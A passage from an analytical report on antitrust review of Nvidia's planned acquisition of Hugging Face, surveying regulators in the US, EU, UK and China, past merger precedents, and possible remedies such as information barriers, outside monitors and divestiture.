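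No second request or formal challenge was public by 29 October, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). That is weak evidence of how the review is going, because the agencies don't normally announce second requests.

#### The European Union

Hugging Face is probably too small for an automatic EU review. The main test requires at least two of the companies involved to have more than €250 million each in annual EU revenue. An alternative test lowers this to €100 million but also requires substantial sales in at least three member states. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is running at about $150 million a year, and *After Dodging $27 Billion in Deals* puts the rate at $100 million two months earlier. The Commission normally uses revenue from the last audited year, which was presumably lower still.

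A member state could refer the purchase to the Commission instead. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that a country can't refer a merger that it has no power to review itself, so the referral would have to come from a country whose rules cover the purchase. Germany can review purchases above €400 million and Austria those above €200 million, even if the target earns little, as long as it does substantial business there. Italy can call in some smaller mergers that threaten competition. The German and Austrian rules are the most obvious route because a price of $12.93 billion is well above both thresholds.

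France has a strong interest in the purchase but perhaps less power over it. Hugging Face has French founders and about half its staff in Paris, and Euronews expected regulators in Paris and Brussels to take an interest (*Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?*, 2026). But French merger rules have traditionally depended on revenue in France, not on where people work. The French competition authority's separate, long-running investigation of Nvidia was almost complete in July, according to *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026), but it concerns Nvidia's conduct and can't block this purchase.

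No EU filing for the Hugging Face sale appears to be public. Companies usually talk to the Commission before filing, and Nvidia's spokesperson said during the Arm case that this stage can last several months for a major transaction, as Fortune (2021) reported. A full investigation can then take about 150 working days, or seven months. If Nvidia filed in January 2027 and the Commission opened a full investigation, the sale would probably miss its target of closing by June.

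#### Britain, China and the current timetable

Companies do not have to notify Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of a merger, but it can open a review on its own initiative. Since 2025 it has been able to do so when one company supplies at least a third of some UK market and has UK revenue above £350 million, provided the other company has a link to the UK. Nvidia very likely meets the first two conditions, and Hugging Face's British users and customers could count as the link.

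China normally requires a merger filing only if at least two of the companies each have about $110 million in Chinese revenue, which Hugging Face surely doesn't. But the Chinese regulator can demand a filing for a smaller merger that may harm competition. It has an obvious interest in this one because Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads from the Hub.

As of 4 December, the purchase still needed regulatory clearance, and the companies aimed to close it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). EconoTimes also writes that Hugging Face would not prioritize Nvidia's hardware over competing chips. That would go further than anything in the written pledge, but it seems to be the outlet's interpretation of "compute-agnostic" rather than a new promise.

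Delangue said Nvidia's leadership changes had not derailed the plan. Nvidia has since reversed those changes, announcing on 23 November that its board had reinstated Huang as president, chief executive and director. Huang, who wrote the pledge, would therefore decide which conditions Nvidia could accept.

### Arm, Run:ai and Mellanox

Regulators have already had to decide how far to trust Nvidia with technology its rivals use. In 2020, Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, a British company that licenses chip designs to much of the industry. In a statement reproduced by PJ Media, Nvidia promised to keep Arm's open licensing while "maintaining the global customer neutrality that has been foundational to its success".

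In December 2021, the FTC sued to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm. It argued that Nvidia would control designs that competitors rely on to develop their own chips, according to TechCentral's *US sues to block Nvidia deal to buy ARM* (2021). The complaint also covered the confidential information that Arm's customers shared with it about unreleased products, some of which would compete with Nvidia's. The FTC feared that Nvidia could exploit this information, and that customers would stop sharing it if Nvidia owned Arm. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022, before the case went to trial.

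Nvidia had also offered binding commitments in Europe. The CMA concluded in 2021 that they would not solve the problem, and the European Commission found Nvidia's initial commitments insufficient when it opened an in-depth investigation. So regulators have sometimes rejected Nvidia's neutrality promises even when it was willing to make them enforceable.

The Arm case's concern about losing access to technology doesn't apply well to Hugging Face's software, because anyone can copy Transformers. Arm owned its designs, and a customer who lost access could not simply copy them. The concern about confidential information is much more relevant. A chip maker that keeps unreleased code in a private Hugging Face repository, or shows it to the Transformers maintainers before a launch, would be in much the same position as Arm's customers.

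The European Commission reviewed and approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, even though the company's revenue was far below the EU's thresholds. Run:ai was an Israeli company that made software for dividing a pool of GPUs among many jobs, and Nvidia agreed to buy it in 2024. The Commission reviewed the deal because Italy called it in and referred it. Nvidia challenged the referral in court, so it might well contest one for Hugging Face.

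The Commission approved the Run:ai purchase without conditions that December. It thought Nvidia was probably dominant in data center GPUs, but Run:ai had no significant position in its own market and customers had credible alternatives. Hugging Face would be a harder case because the alternatives to the Hub are much weaker.

Mellanox is the only one of the three deals where a regulator imposed conditions. Nvidia agreed in 2019 to pay $6.9 billion for the company, which makes networking equipment that links servers in a data center. China approved the purchase in 2020 on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers fairly, not force them to buy GPUs and networking equipment together, and keep both working with other companies' products. Nvidia also had to give rivals information about new Mellanox products within 90 days of its own teams receiving it. It could ask China to lift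 the conditions after six years.

The 90-day rule is relevant to Hugging Face because it covered early access, which the pledge does not. The same rule would be weak today, however, because many open-weight models stay popular for less than three months.

In September 2025 China's regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia broke the Mellanox conditions, but it didn't publish details. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, whose export controls had barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so Nvidia may have been unable to obey both governments. The finding is therefore poor evidence that Nvidia ignores conditions when it is free to follow them.

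### Turning the pledge into obligations

#### Guaranteed technical access

The closest precedent for the concern about Transformers is Broadcom's purchase of VMware, which the European Commission approved with conditions in July 2023. VMware made software that lets one server act as many. Broadcom sold cards that connect servers to storage, and its only real competitor was Marvell. The Commission feared that Broadcom would make VMware's software work worse with Marvell's cards, much as Hartford fears that Nvidia will make Transformers work worse with AMD's chips.

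Broadcom had to give Marvell and any future competitor the same technical information and support that its own card business received. It had to release the code of its drivers (the programs that let a computer use the cards) so that competitors could reuse it. It also had to separate the staff who certified rivals' cards from the staff who developed its own. The commitments last ten years.

Regulators could require the Transformers maintainers to show Nvidia's chip engineers a new model design no earlier than they show it to every other chip maker that has signed a confidentiality agreement. Regulators could also require the maintainers to accept or reject each outside contribution within 15 working days and give a reason. These rules cover procedure, so nobody would need to decide how fast an AMD chip should be.

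Such rules would not cover the Hub's rankings, default providers, free credits or prices. Prices became an issue after Broadcom bought VMware. Broadcom stopped selling permanent licenses and moved customers to bundles, and CISPE, a trade group for European cloud companies, asked an EU court to annul the approval of the purchase. Customers of Bright Computing had a similar experience after Nvidia bought the company.

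#### Separated data

The Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, in December 2020. It worried that Google would use people's health data to target advertising, so it required Google to store data from European users' devices separately from the data it uses for advertising. This requirement lasts ten years, and the Commission can extend it by up to another ten.

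Nvidia could accept a similar barrier between the Hub's records and its own chip, sales and pricing teams. A rule about personal data, like the one for Fitbit, would leave out most of what a chip maker wants to know, so the barrier would also have to cover company-level records, private repositories, access lists and billing for inference.

Even a perfect information barrier would not speed up a kernel for AMD. A maintainer who reviewed AMD's code in April would also still know it when helping Nvidia's engineers in May, so Hugging Face would need different people for the two tasks, as Broadcom did.

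#### An outside monitor with a fixed term

The VMware and Fitbit decisions each provided for a trustee to check that the company kept its commitments. For steering, a better model may be the technical committee that a US court set up to watch Microsoft after an antitrust settlement in 2002. Its three experts had their own staff and could read Microsoft's source code. A similar committee could examine the Trending formula and the speed tests for inference providers without making them public, so publishers still could not game them.

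The committee could enforce only the rules it was given. If the conditions banned extra weight for Nvidia's models but didn't cover free computing, Nvidia could offer $5 a month of it on its own GPUs and the committee would have no grounds to object. A ten-year term, as in the two European cases, would be safer than a five-year one. GitHub kept its separate chief executive for almost seven years before Microsoft absorbed the role, so a five-year term running from mid-2027 to mid-2032 could expire before a similar change at Hugging Face.

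#### Contracts with rivals

Nvidia could also bind itself by contract before a regulator acts. When Microsoft was trying to buy the game company Activision Blizzard, it signed ten-year contracts to supply games to competitors, including Nvidia. Nvidia had been worried about the purchase but supported it after signing. Nvidia could now offer AMD, Google and Amazon ten-year contracts covering access to Transformers and confidentiality. AMD could then sue over a breach itself, which it couldn't do if Nvidia had only made a promise in a blog post. New chip makers would get no protection unless Nvidia offered the same terms to anyone.

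### The case against conditions

Much of the favoritism critics fear is hard to describe in a rule. *After Dodging $27 Billion in Deals* suggests requiring Nvidia to maintain the Optimum libraries for AMD's and Intel's chips with "equal vigor", but that could mean equal spending, staff or results. Equal spending would be wasteful when Nvidia has nearly all the users, and equal results would make Hugging Face responsible for flaws in AMD's own software.

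Procedural rules are clearer but still difficult to police. Suppose AMD submits 12 contributions to Transformers in a quarter and typically waits 11 days for a decision, while Nvidia submits 60 and typically waits six. Nvidia explains the gap by saying that three of AMD's contributions were unusually large. With so few cases, a monitor would have to read the code to judge that explanation, and might need a year of data to find a pattern, by which time the models in question would be out of date.

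A company can also break conditions for years and keep what it bought. The US Justice Department let Live Nation, a concert promoter, merge with Ticketmaster in 2010 on the condition that it would not punish venues for using other ticket sellers. In 2019 the department said Live Nation had repeatedly broken that condition. It had the conditions extended and tightened, then sued in 2024 to break the company up. Violations could be harder to detect at Hugging Face, because a chip maker might never learn that it had lost a customer because of a Hugging Face default, whereas venues knew when they lost a concert.

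Rules that are too strict could also hurt users. If Hugging Face had to release support for every chip on the same day, and AMD's kernel took 40 days longer than Nvidia's, owners of Nvidia cards would wait 40 days with no benefit to anyone. If a monitor had to approve each change to Trending, spammers could exploit a flaw for weeks while Hugging Face waited for approval. Rivals might complain about harmless changes to slow Nvidia down. Good drafting can avoid some of these problems. For example, a rule could require Hugging Face to show the code to all chip makers on the same day but let each release its support when it was ready.

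The Register says regulators should block the purchase, according to Huxiu's Chinese summary. It compares Nvidia to a carmaker that wants to buy both the main fuel distributor and the main system for training mechanics. It argues that Nvidia could disadvantage competitors without dropping support for them, by giving its own products better documentation and earlier support. If the purchase were blocked, regulators wouldn't have to monitor documentation for ten years.

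The comparison with fuel is unfair in one respect, because anyone can copy an open-weight model. The comparison with training mechanics is better, because developers learn from Hugging Face's documentation. A condition that required equally good examples for every chip would be nearly impossible to enforce. To block the purchase instead, the US government would have to persuade a court that harm was likely. It lost its challenge to AT&T's purchase of Time Warner in 2018, partly because Time Warner's Turner television business had offered distributors arbitration over prices and promised not to cut off its channels during disputes. Nvidia could strengthen its defense in the same way by signing contracts with AMD and Google first.

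Regulators could also require Nvidia to give up part of Hugging Face. If Nvidia had to transfer the Transformers library to an independent foundation before the acquisition closed, nobody would need to measure how actively the library's AMD support was maintained, because Nvidia would no longer control that work. Nvidia might still influence the library by paying many of its engineers. The Hub would need its own conditions on ranking and data, but the monitor could concentrate on those.
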